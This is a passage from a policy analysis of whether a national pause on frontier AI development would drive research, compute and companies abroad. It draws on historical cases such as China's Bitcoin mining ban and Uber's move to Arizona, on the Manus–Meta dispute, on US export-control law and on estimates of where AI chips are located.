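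The forecast could be far too low. Tax changes usually alter take-home pay by a few per cent, and people may respond differently to a large change. The same problem arose when the government tried to show that employers would keep applying under the new visa fee. It analysed how they had responded to much smaller fees, including an increase of 920 dollars. IFP objected that those responses are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a fee of more than 100,000 dollars, and the collapse in petitions under the earlier fee supports the objection. A ban is even more extreme, because a researcher in a paused country could not do frontier work there at any salary, whereas an inventor who pays a higher tax can go on inventing. Researchers who care about little besides frontier work might all want to leave.

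The estimate could also be too high, because the inventors in the tax studies could choose among many countries with working laboratories. A frontier researcher needs a foreign employer with thousands of chips to spare, and elasticities estimated from patents don't account for this. If laboratories abroad had enough compute for only 50 newcomers, about 50 could usefully continue their work there, even if 466 wanted to.

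## Cases in which an activity was restricted in one place

Visa and tax rules make a place more or less attractive, but people there can still do their jobs. Governments have sometimes blocked an activity that stayed legal elsewhere, which is closer to what a pause would do. An industry that leaves attracts more attention than one that stays, so a list of famous cases would exaggerate how much activity moves abroad. In the last two cases below, scientists could have left in large numbers, but most stayed.

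| Case | What the authorities restricted | What had to move | How fast it moved | How much people hid at home | Did the destination later close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, China, 2021 | All mining | Machines | Within months | A great deal | Partly, in Kazakhstan |
| Uber's self-driving cars, California, 2016 | Road tests without a permit | 16 cars | In a day | Nothing known | Yes, in 2018 |
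| Encryption, United States, 1990s | Exports of strong products | Programming work | Over years | Little need, since home use was legal | No |
| Embryonic stem cells, United States, 2001 | Federal money for work on new cell lines | Scientists and laboratories | Few left | Little need, since other funding was legal | No |
| Gene splicing, Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | The riskier experiments | Scientists | A few left within months | Nothing known | No |

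### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. In a process called mining, computers around the world compete to add the next batch of payments to its public ledger, and the winner receives new coins. They compete by guessing numbers, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses its machines make. The network's hashrate is the number of guesses all miners make per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

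China dominated Bitcoin mining until 2021, when its government began to shut mines down, citing risks to financial stability and the need to save energy. The closures came in late spring and early summer, and a blanket ban followed in September, according to Forkast. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share from the internet addresses of miners in pools, which are groups that share their winnings. The last column of the table comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), which uses a different method.

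| Share of world hashrate (per cent) | April 2021, before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 | 0 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| United States | 17 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 | under 3 |
| Russia | 7 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Canada | 3 | 9.6 | 6.5 | under 3 |

Bitcoin's global hashrate fell by roughly 70 per cent after China's ban, to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that it was almost back to its pre-ban level about six months later, at 194 EH/s on 21 December, and that it set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022.

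Some of this growth would have happened anyway, so it does not show that all the banned mining moved abroad. China's share had been falling for at least a year before the crackdown, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*. Kazakhstan's share had risen from 1.4 per cent in September 2019 to 8.2 per cent in April 2021, as Fortune (2021) notes, and the American share doubled in the first half of 2021. Bitcoin also pays out about the same number of coins however many machines compete for them. When Chinese miners switched off, everyone else's machines earned more, which gave foreign miners a reason to expand even if no Chinese machines moved abroad.

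The leakage rate for the first few months can be roughly estimated from Cambridge's country figures, which cover whole months rather than single days like those above. They imply a network of about 150 EH/s in January 2021. If the network was the same size just before the ban, China had 46 per cent of it, or 69 EH/s, and the rest of the world had 81. In August the total was about 121 EH/s, apparently all outside China. The rest of the world had therefore gained 40 EH/s and China had lost 69, a leakage rate of nearly 60 per cent.

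That figure is probably much too high, because many of the miners counted as foreign were still in China. China's reported hashrate jumped from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September. The Cambridge Centre doubts that anyone could have found or built secret sites on that scale in a month. It thinks many miners had kept running all summer behind foreign internet addresses, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. If those 30 EH/s were already running in China in August, the country had lost only 39 EH/s and the rest of the world had gained only 10, so the leakage rate falls to about a quarter. The same calculation for January 2022 gives more than 200 per cent, but mostly because mining had boomed worldwide by then.

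Work that continues secretly at home defeats a ban just as well as leakage, the movement of work abroad. In China, hidden mining may have mattered more than relocation during the first summer, and it has continued. The country had about 14 per cent of the world's hashrate in October 2025 and 12 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the latter figure reported by ForkLog (2026). GulfBase (2025) reports that miners were using cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces. Suppliers of mining machines pointed repeatedly to Xinjiang in the far west, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025), though public data give no breakdown by region. The ban has had a lasting effect, since China once had almost half of the industry, but even a powerful state has not ended mining there in five years of prohibition.

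Kazakhstan became less welcoming to miners within months. Their hashrate peaked in October 2021. Repeated power cuts followed, and in January 2022 a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop temporarily. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Russia has plentiful energy and borders China, but its share of mining fell by more than half between August 2021 and January 2022, while its central bank lobbied for a ban. Russia later became the second-largest mining country, so a destination that discourages newcomers at first can still become more welcoming.

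The move may also have made mining dirtier. Many Chinese miners had used hydroelectric power in Sichuan, whereas Kazakhstan generated 87 per cent of its electricity from fossil fuels. The Cambridge Centre cites research suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's effect on the climate. Opponents of an AI pause similarly predict that the work will move to less careful people.

### Why a frontier data centre is harder to move or hide

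A typical mining machine in 2021 was about the size of a shoebox, weighed around 15 kilograms and used as much electricity as a powerful kettle. It needed a power supply, a fan and a modest internet connection. Each machine works independently, so an owner can split 10,000 of them among 20 sheds with almost no loss. The owner can also load them into a shipping container and plug them in on another continent.

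These qualities made it easy for miners to hide. China's reported share in January 2022 was about 40 exahashes (40 million trillion guesses) per second. If each machine made roughly 100 trillion guesses per second, that would have taken about 400,000 machines using 1.3 gigawatts, about as much as one of the largest AI data centres. But with 500 machines at each site, the miners would have had about 800 sites, each using no more power than a small factory. Some drew electricity from sources off the public grid, where no utility would notice.

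Frontier AI training draws a similar amount of power at one site or a few. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers link tens of thousands of them with very fast cables. One rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips weighs well over a tonne, uses about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The building needs its own substation, and its construction is visible in satellite images. A company could fly the chips abroad, but it couldn't use them until somebody had built a suitable site there, which usually takes a year or more.

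Former Bitcoin mining sites might shorten the wait, because they already have large power connections. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes a wave of capital moving from Bitcoin mining towards AI. But a fan-cooled mining shed doesn't have the cooling or internal network that frontier training needs, so the owner would have to rebuild most of it.

Some frontier research doesn't need a giant cluster. A team can test a new algorithm on a few hundred chips, which together draw less than a megawatt and fit in an ordinary commercial building. If a pause covered small experiments as well as large training runs, inspectors would have to look for sites much more like the hidden mines of Xinjiang.

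### Uber's cars leave for Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required and that Google, Ford and General Motors had all obtained. Uber argued that it did not need one because people sat in the front seats ready to take over, as in Teslas on autopilot. California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. The next day, Uber put them on trucks to Arizona (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

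Uber's move from California to Arizona was regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a place with looser rules to avoid stricter ones. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had signed an order in 2015 to encourage self-driving tests, and the state required only ordinary registration. Ducey advertised Arizona on social media as an alternative while Uber's dispute with California was still going on, according to Galvan's *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016). Uber also already had people in Arizona and had been working with the University of Arizona on mapping since 2015, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016).

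Those earlier links make the case less clear. Fortune (2016) could not tell whether Uber was reacting to California or had planned to test in Arizona anyway. If Uber had already planned the tests, California's decision changed only their date and perhaps the number of cars, and only that difference would count as leakage. Uber also came back to California, accepting in March 2017 the kind of permit it had refused three months earlier.

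On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's tests eight days later, and in May Uber closed its self-driving operation in the state. Federal investigators later found that Arizona's weak oversight of such tests had contributed to the crash.

The destination therefore stopped allowing the activity, but only after someone had died. A country that took in a frontier AI laboratory during a pause might likewise restrict it after an accident. But that restriction would come too late if the first serious accident were the catastrophe that the pause was meant to prevent.

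Unlike Uber, the other large developers kept their California permits, although Alphabet and General Motors also tested in Arizona. Alphabet's project, now called Waymo, opened its first public driverless taxi service near Phoenix and later opened one in San Francisco. The industry stayed in California under the permit requirement, but companies could get a permit without much trouble, an option they would not have had under a ban.

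### Encryption spreads under export controls

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, software that scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. American companies could write and sell it at home, but the web browsers they sold abroad generally had keys of only 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the 128-bit keys in domestic versions were vastly harder to break.

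Opponents of the controls said that foreign companies would sell what the controls kept American companies from selling, and surveys of foreign products supported them. One survey found 656 foreign encryption products in 29 countries by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) later found 805 in 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. On average, the foreign products were as good as American ones. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of Europe's internet banking market.

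These counts show that strong encryption was available abroad, but they are much weaker evidence that the controls were the reason. Hoffman and colleagues searched for only three weeks, and some of the 149 additional products may have existed but gone unlisted in 1997. A count also gives a student's free program the same weight as a product with millions of users. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

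Some encryption development moved abroad. Three American companies, PGP, RSA and Sun, bought expertise in countries with looser rules and kept it there, which let them ship products from those countries. No American engineer had to emigrate. An AI company whose development was paused could try the same thing by buying a foreign laboratory and letting its staff continue, unless the law also covered foreign subsidiaries.

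But Hoffman and colleagues did not think the United States was losing the technology, because many countries already had the expertise. When the American government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad. Much of the foreign growth therefore came from rivals using their own people to catch up. Some of those people had trained in the United States and gone home to start companies, as Yang Zhilin later did in AI.

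The foreign share of encryption products appears to have grown after the government eased the controls in 2000, which supports this interpretation. If the controls had been the main reason for development abroad, the share should have stopped growing or shrunk. It was about 41 per cent in the 1997 survey. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, of which 546, or 63 per cent, were foreign. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys used different methods and very few products from 1999 were still around. The government had eased the controls under pressure from industry and from the Bernstein case, a lawsuit over whether computer code is protected speech.

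Encryption is also about as mobile as an industry can be. Schneier and colleagues describe how the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, and people in France, Germany and Tanzania each continued developing it from the published code. The encryption company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year. Anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them as easily as code, but making a better model takes far more computing power than improving TrueCrypt did.

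The export rule also left American programmers free to do their work at home, so they had little reason to leave. A pause in AI development would give researchers a much stronger reason. More AI work may therefore move than the 1990s case suggests, although the need for compute makes such work harder to move.

### Departures that mostly did not happen

Few American stem-cell scientists emigrated after August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Privately funded research stayed legal. Aaron Levine's survey of stem-cell scientists and other biomedical researchers is often cited as evidence of a brain drain. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his finding that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer from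 abroad in the past year. But Levine counted offers, not moves, and BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes his warning that there were too few foreign offers for firm conclusions. His companion paper, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006), found that 34 per cent of stem-cell laboratory heads thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent of other laboratory heads, but many of them could have gone to another American university. Publication records, which do reveal moves, show no clear difference between stem-cell scientists and other biologists in how many went abroad. Departures rose briefly in 2003 and soon fell back. Californians voted in 2004 to spend three billion dollars on the field, and the share of relocating embryonic stem-cell scientists who chose California rose from about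 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006. The funding limits did reduce American research on these cells, at first by roughly 35 to 40 per cent, though Furman, Murray and Stern found that the effect weakened in later years. Because so few scientists had emigrated, much of the lost work evidently went undone for a time.

Stem-cell scientists could move to California instead of leaving the country. AI researchers would not have a similar option under a national pause, because states could not permit work that federal law prohibited. The stem-cell case is therefore better evidence of how researchers respond to a cut in federal funding than of how they respond to a ban.

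In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from doing the riskier kinds of gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved to the California Institute of Technology to continue his work, but most of his colleagues stayed. In February 1977 the city let the experiments resume under its own safety rules. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, set up in Cambridge in 1982, and the city now has one of the densest clusters of such companies in the world.

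Maniatis did important work in California and returned to Harvard a few years later. One departure like his could matter a great deal in AI, but Cambridge kept its place in genetic research after the halt. The halt was short, the scientists kept their posts, and they could see the city working out terms under which they might resume their work. Irving's plan for a company pause has the same features. Many more people might have left Cambridge if the halt had had no visible end.

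Threats to move abroad are also poor evidence, since opponents of a rule gain from making them. AI companies have made such threats, and these deserve the same scepticism as the stories of stem-cell scientists fleeing.

### What separates the activities that moved

Five cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters, but four conditions help to explain the differences.

Uber had to move only 16 cars and some trucks, and a Bitcoin miner only a container, but a biologist who moved had to give up colleagues, students and a laboratory that had taken years to build. When Levine asked stem-cell scientists what would influence a move, they rated the network of collaborators and the quality of the facilities above state funding. Frontier AI researchers would have similar ties, and their main equipment is harder to ship than a biologist's, though they might be able to rent computers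 abroad.

Activities restarted quickly in Arizona and Kazakhstan because much of what they needed was already there, perhaps for other reasons. Arizona had the right rules, an eager governor and an existing Uber team before the dispute began, and Kazakhstan already had miners and cheap power. Both places turned against the newcomers once the problems became obvious. An AI company would be in Uber's position if it already had a research office and a large data centre in a country without a pause, but not if it had to start from nothing.

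None of these cases properly tests whether cutting off a few key suppliers would limit relocation, because no government tried to cut off supplies to the activity abroad. Chinese companies made most of the world's cryptocurrency mining machines, and Beijing could have stopped them from exporting, but it wanted mining out of China and didn't mind where it went. Encryption had no supplier to cut off, since the best methods were in published papers. Frontier AI depends on a handful of companies for its chips and for the machines that make them. A government could use this dependence to keep leakage well below the level seen in mining, provided that the countries where those companies operate agreed to help.

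**Weak enforcement at home.** When enforcement is lax, hiding work is easier than moving it, as the Chinese miners found. Strict enforcement can push work elsewhere. California's regulators could see every Uber car on the road, so Uber couldn't hide the cars and moved them out of the state the next day. Similarly, if inspectors found every large cluster in the United States, secret training there would end, but some companies would then look abroad. To prevent that, the government would also have to control what leaves the country, which China didn't do with the mining machines and California had no power to do with Uber's 16 cars.

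## Companies that moved, threatened to move or were stopped

In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Sam Altman warned that OpenAI could "cease operating" there if it could not comply (Perrigo, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*, 2023). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, answered that Altman would not change the direction of the law (The Decoder, *AI overregulation*, 2023). Two days after his warning, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023). The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI still does business there.

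Altman was threatening to withdraw a product from Europe. OpenAI did its frontier research in California, so it would have lost customers by leaving but would not have moved any of that research.

In August 2024 OpenAI told the California state senator Scott Wiener that his bill SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. Wiener replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in California.

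In 2025, OpenAI's leaders also discussed leaving California if state officials obstructed the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, on which $19 billion of funding depended. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that a spokesperson denied any concrete plans. In October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the conversion in court. He told Fortune (2025) that the concessions he had won included "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". Altman had assured Bonta about two weeks earlier that the company would stay and expand, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California*.

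If OpenAI never meant to leave, it gave up nothing by promising to stay, though the talk of leaving had made the promise valuable to Bonta. In all these disputes the companies ended up with terms they could accept, so their staying is only weak evidence of what they would do under a pause, which would forbid their most important work.

### Manus

Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved abroad, and the Chinese government then tried to assert control over it. Manus's product is an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. The agent runs on other companies' models, so Manus was not a frontier developer and could leave without moving a large data centre.

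Manus was founded in 2022 under the name Butterfly Effect. Its AI agent became famous in March 2025, and the next month the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*. The United States had just restricted investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury reportedly looked into Benchmark's stake. In July, Manus announced that it had moved from Beijing to Singapore. A Singaporean company could also hope to get advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls kept from Chinese ones, as Gordon (2026) notes in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*. China had not forbidden Manus's work, and the company was therefore escaping American rules about Chinese companies at least as much as anything Beijing had done.

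In late December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than two billion dollars and would close Manus's remaining business in China. Five people with knowledge of the matter told Wu, Chen and Baptista of Reuters that neither company had asked Beijing to approve the sale or the earlier move. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*.

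In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

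On 27 April China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The order was a single sentence that gave no reasons and named the Manus "project" but no particular legal entity. China had never before reversed a completed deal under its 2021 rules on foreign investment and national security, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and the earlier investors had received their money from the sale.

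Meta complied. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports that in August Manus announced it would become independent again and delete some of the user data it had gathered since the sale. In October it raised more than 500 million dollars from Tencent and other investors, at a reported value of four billion, about twice what Meta had paid. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that Manus plans to hire in China again as well as abroad. Manus has also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a Hong Kong stock market listing. That process would start in 2027 at the earliest,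 according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

### What a new headquarters changed

Moving to Singapore did not end China's power over Manus. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *The Manus Decision* (2026), Chinese officials based their order to reverse the company's sale on where its engineers had developed the technology and gained their expertise, and gave little weight to where the company was registered. Officials used the rules on foreign investment because these cover any "important information technology" and allow a finished sale to be reversed. Export controls would not have allowed that, and China's list of controlled technologies had no entry for language models or agents.

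Morgan Lewis thinks China's ability to enforce a claim of this kind depends on what the parties still have there. The founders had personal ties in China and came when Beijing summoned them. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise on its services. A company whose founders had no relatives in China, and whose buyer had no business there, might have ignored the order.

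Accounts also differ on how completely Manus had left China. Morgan Lewis describes the original Chinese company as dissolved, but TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reports that two affiliates in Beijing were still active. If TechNode is right, the case is weaker evidence about companies that have cut every tie to China.

Beijing reversed Manus's sale to Meta but did not order Manus to return from Singapore. The reversal came four months after the sale, too late to recover everything Meta had learned, even if everyone obeyed the order. Andy Han, a lawyer in Qingdao, told Wu and colleagues that nobody can easily undo what engineers have already absorbed.

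Gordon suggests that Chinese entrepreneurs may now respond by setting up abroad from the start, before they have anything in China for the state to claim. If founders expected a pause in AI development, they might also start their companies abroad. This would hardly apply to OpenAI or Google, which already have most of their assets in the United States.

### Why a frontier company might be unable to leave the United States

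*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes the fullest argument for the claim in its title. To escape American control, a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because anything it left behind would give the government leverage over it. The president could block most of this under two existing laws, without asking Congress.

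The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Commerce Department's rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country, and they cover advanced AI chips. Shipping a chip abroad counts as an export even if the company is only moving it to its own building.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the government freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once a president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A relocating company would need many such transactions, such as renting offices and buying electricity. A court has ruled against tariffs that President Trump imposed under the Act, but Redwood thinks the ruling matters little here because blocking asset transfers, unlike imposing tariffs, is not a form of taxation.

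| What the company has to move | What the EAR could stop | What IEEPA could stop | What might still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shipments from the United States, and sales of new chips by foreign factories that rely on American equipment | Payments for freight, buildings and replacement chips | Chips that are already abroad |
| Staff | The sharing of controlled technology with foreigners | Very little, since the Act exempts ordinary travel | Anyone with a foreign job and a visa |
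| Money | Nothing | Transfers of company funds | Employees' own savings |
| Intellectual property | Exports of weights and code, if the rules cover them | A sale or licence to a foreign company | What people remember, and files copied in secret |

A frontier AI company could not realistically move abroad in secret. Redwood notes that smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of people. Banks, cloud providers and shipping companies that helped would also be breaking the law.

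A company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood expects such a company to lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, though Redwood has no good estimates of where each developer's computing takes place. To replace the chips it left behind, the company would have to buy from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software. The US government could threaten to cut those manufacturers off, as it did to keep chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Any international bank that wanted to keep its American business would refuse the company as a customer, which would make it hard even to pay salaries.

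Redwood also expects the government to use these powers. It compares a frontier company leaving to Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, announcing a move to Canada. Officials in both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and the United States has pressed even close allies over bank secrecy, chip exports and trade with Iran. If Redwood is right, threats like those OpenAI made to Europe and California would have little effect on a national pause.

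### Objections

The US government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and has encouraged American companies to build data centres in the Gulf, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that it would stop a frontier AI company from leaving. Redwood replies that American companies profit from these sales and that the government can stop them later, whereas a frontier company's departure would benefit nobody in the US and would be hard to reverse. This is a fair account of what officials would want, but today's exports also put machines in other countries that a company or a group of emigrants might rent during a pause, and a later change of policy would not bring those machines back.

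Redwood's claim that moving intellectual property would be illegal is too strong for model weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The government might not be able to use IEEPA instead, because it exempts "informational materials", and a company could argue that weights qualify. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

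The government could close this gap quickly, because the exemption does not protect material that export law already controls for national security reasons. If the Commerce Department put model weights back on its control list, both laws would probably cover them. The department's mid-2026 order to Anthropic, which cut foreign nationals off from two models, suggests it can act fast against a single company. But the new control would have to take effect by the day the pause began, since copying the weights takes minutes.

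A company could also move its headquarters and researchers to Europe and keep using American data centres over the internet. This might work for a while if the company merely disliked American politics. It would not avoid a pause on training, because the pause would apply to the data centres regardless of who was using them.

Gradual expansion is a harder objection to answer. A company could open research offices and data centres abroad over several years for ordinary commercial reasons, and then have somewhere to send the work when a pause began. Redwood predicts a substantial backlash, but so far the US government has often welcomed such projects. Glennon's study of visa limits found that American multinationals shifted jobs to their existing foreign offices, and no law stopped them.

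In the earlier worked example, ten researchers moved to a country with 5 units of compute, and the leakage rate was 3.5 per cent. Suppose that 20 of the home country's 72 units had already been in that country and that the pause did not cover them. The destination would then have 20 researchers and 25 units, its output would rise from 7.1 to 22.4, and the leakage rate would be about 18 per cent. Even if nobody moved and local researchers took over the machines, the rate would be about 10 per cent.

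The government could prevent most of that by writing the pause to cover foreign subsidiaries. American sanctions on Iran already bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. The parent company would still be in the United States, with its executives, bank accounts and shareholders, so the authorities could punish it there. A subsidiary could escape only if the parent actually gave up control of it, and IEEPA lets a president block that kind of sale to foreign owners.

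### Staff who leave one at a time

Neither law does much to stop an engineer from resigning and taking a job in another country. The French company Mistral shows how easily departing employees can form a new developer. Its three founders had worked in the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta, so they did not have to emigrate to start the company there in 2023. Mistral has since bought American-designed chips without objection from the US government.

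Redwood accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, but argues that they would lose the lead. They couldn't take the weights, the company's funds or enough chips, and what they remembered probably wouldn't be enough to compete with the companies that stayed. Mistral's record fits this argument. Its founders knew how two of the leading laboratories worked and raised a lot of money, but its models still trail the best American ones.

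This answer works for Redwood's question of whether the United States could lose its leading companies, but it works less well for a pause. Redwood compares the emigrants with American rivals that are still training larger models every few months. During a pause those rivals would stop advancing, so a foreign laboratory that could otherwise never have kept up with them might eventually pass them.

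A large group leaving together would also attract more attention from the US government, which has no reason to care about three researchers moving to Paris. If 300 people with frontier know-how resigned in the first month of a pause and all joined one laboratory in Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department could block chip sales to that laboratory, which would be easier than stopping the people from leaving. If they joined many existing foreign developers instead, the department would find it much harder to respond, because it would have to restrict many companies that had broken no American law.

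### Would the government that paused also guard the border?

Redwood is confident that Washington would act, largely because the government wants to stay ahead in AI. That reason would be weaker under a pause, because the government would already have accepted some loss of its lead and would value a company less if it was not allowed to build better models. Whether officials still used the EAR and IEEPA would depend on why they had paused.

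If the US government paused frontier AI because it thought the technology could cause a catastrophe, it would have a strong reason to stop the work from moving abroad, since a catastrophe there could kill Americans too. It would also still want to keep weights and know-how away from China. With both motives, it would probably restrict what leaves the country more strictly than the government Redwood has in mind, which cares mainly about its lead.

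A pause could also come from anger about lost jobs, or about data centres that raise electricity bills. A government with those motives might be content for the work to move abroad, much as Beijing was when Bitcoin miners left, because its voters would get what they wanted even if all of it moved.

Congress might pass a pause over the president's objections, or a new president who opposes the pause might inherit it. Redwood counts it as a strength that the president can use both laws without Congress, but a reluctant president could also leave them unused and grant export licences freely. A pause law would be more secure if it directly banned the export of chips and weights and left the president no choice. That would also avoid a weakness in IEEPA, which requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. Redwood thinks courts would accept frontier AI slipping out of American control as such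 a threat, but a company's lawyers would reply that the government had said the danger came from laboratories in California.

Companies may also have time to move before their government tries to stop them. Manus had been in Singapore for about six months before Chinese officials announced a review, which they did only because an American company was buying Manus. The 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act would give American companies even longer to leave. The government could remove most of that time with an export rule that took effect the day a pause bill was introduced in Congress, but it would then be restricting companies because of a bill that might never pass.

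Other countries would have fewer ways than the United States to keep their companies. Britain can block foreign takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, and it controls some exports, but it can't cut a departing company off from the world's chip factories or from banks that need dollars. Its most important laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. A British pause would stop work in London, but Google could immediately give the next training run to its staff in California unless the United States paused too.

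## Measurements of where AI chips are and who can use them

Nobody keeps a complete register of the AI chips that researchers who moved abroad would need, but several estimates show roughly which countries have them. Most use H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. A newer chip that is four times as fast counts as four.

### How much is in each country

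The most recent figures are from *Geopolitics of AI*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate combines production data with customs records, which work well here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share is growing and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

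Customs records show where a chip arrived, but someone may have moved it since. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that for 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Missing such transfers would mostly make China's share of AI chips look too small.

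A different method, counting known clusters of chips, gives a similar estimate for the United States. Epoch AI used it to estimate that in May 2025 the country had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because so little is public, so China's true share could be well above 10 per cent. All other countries together have between 10 and 18 per cent, depending on the method.

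### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This figure measures ownership, though it is close to the share of compute located in the United States. A Microsoft chip in Sweden counts as American-owned, but an American pause would apply to it only if the law bound American companies abroad.

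The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their machines from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
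| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world's stock of AI compute at the time. Most AI compute therefore belonged to owners who used it for other purposes, such as ordinary cloud business or recommending videos. Some of them would presumably rent it to a new laboratory that paid enough.

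### How much the rest of the world could offer

A rough calculation shows how much compute lies outside the two leading countries.

1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which relies mainly on data from 2025, puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.
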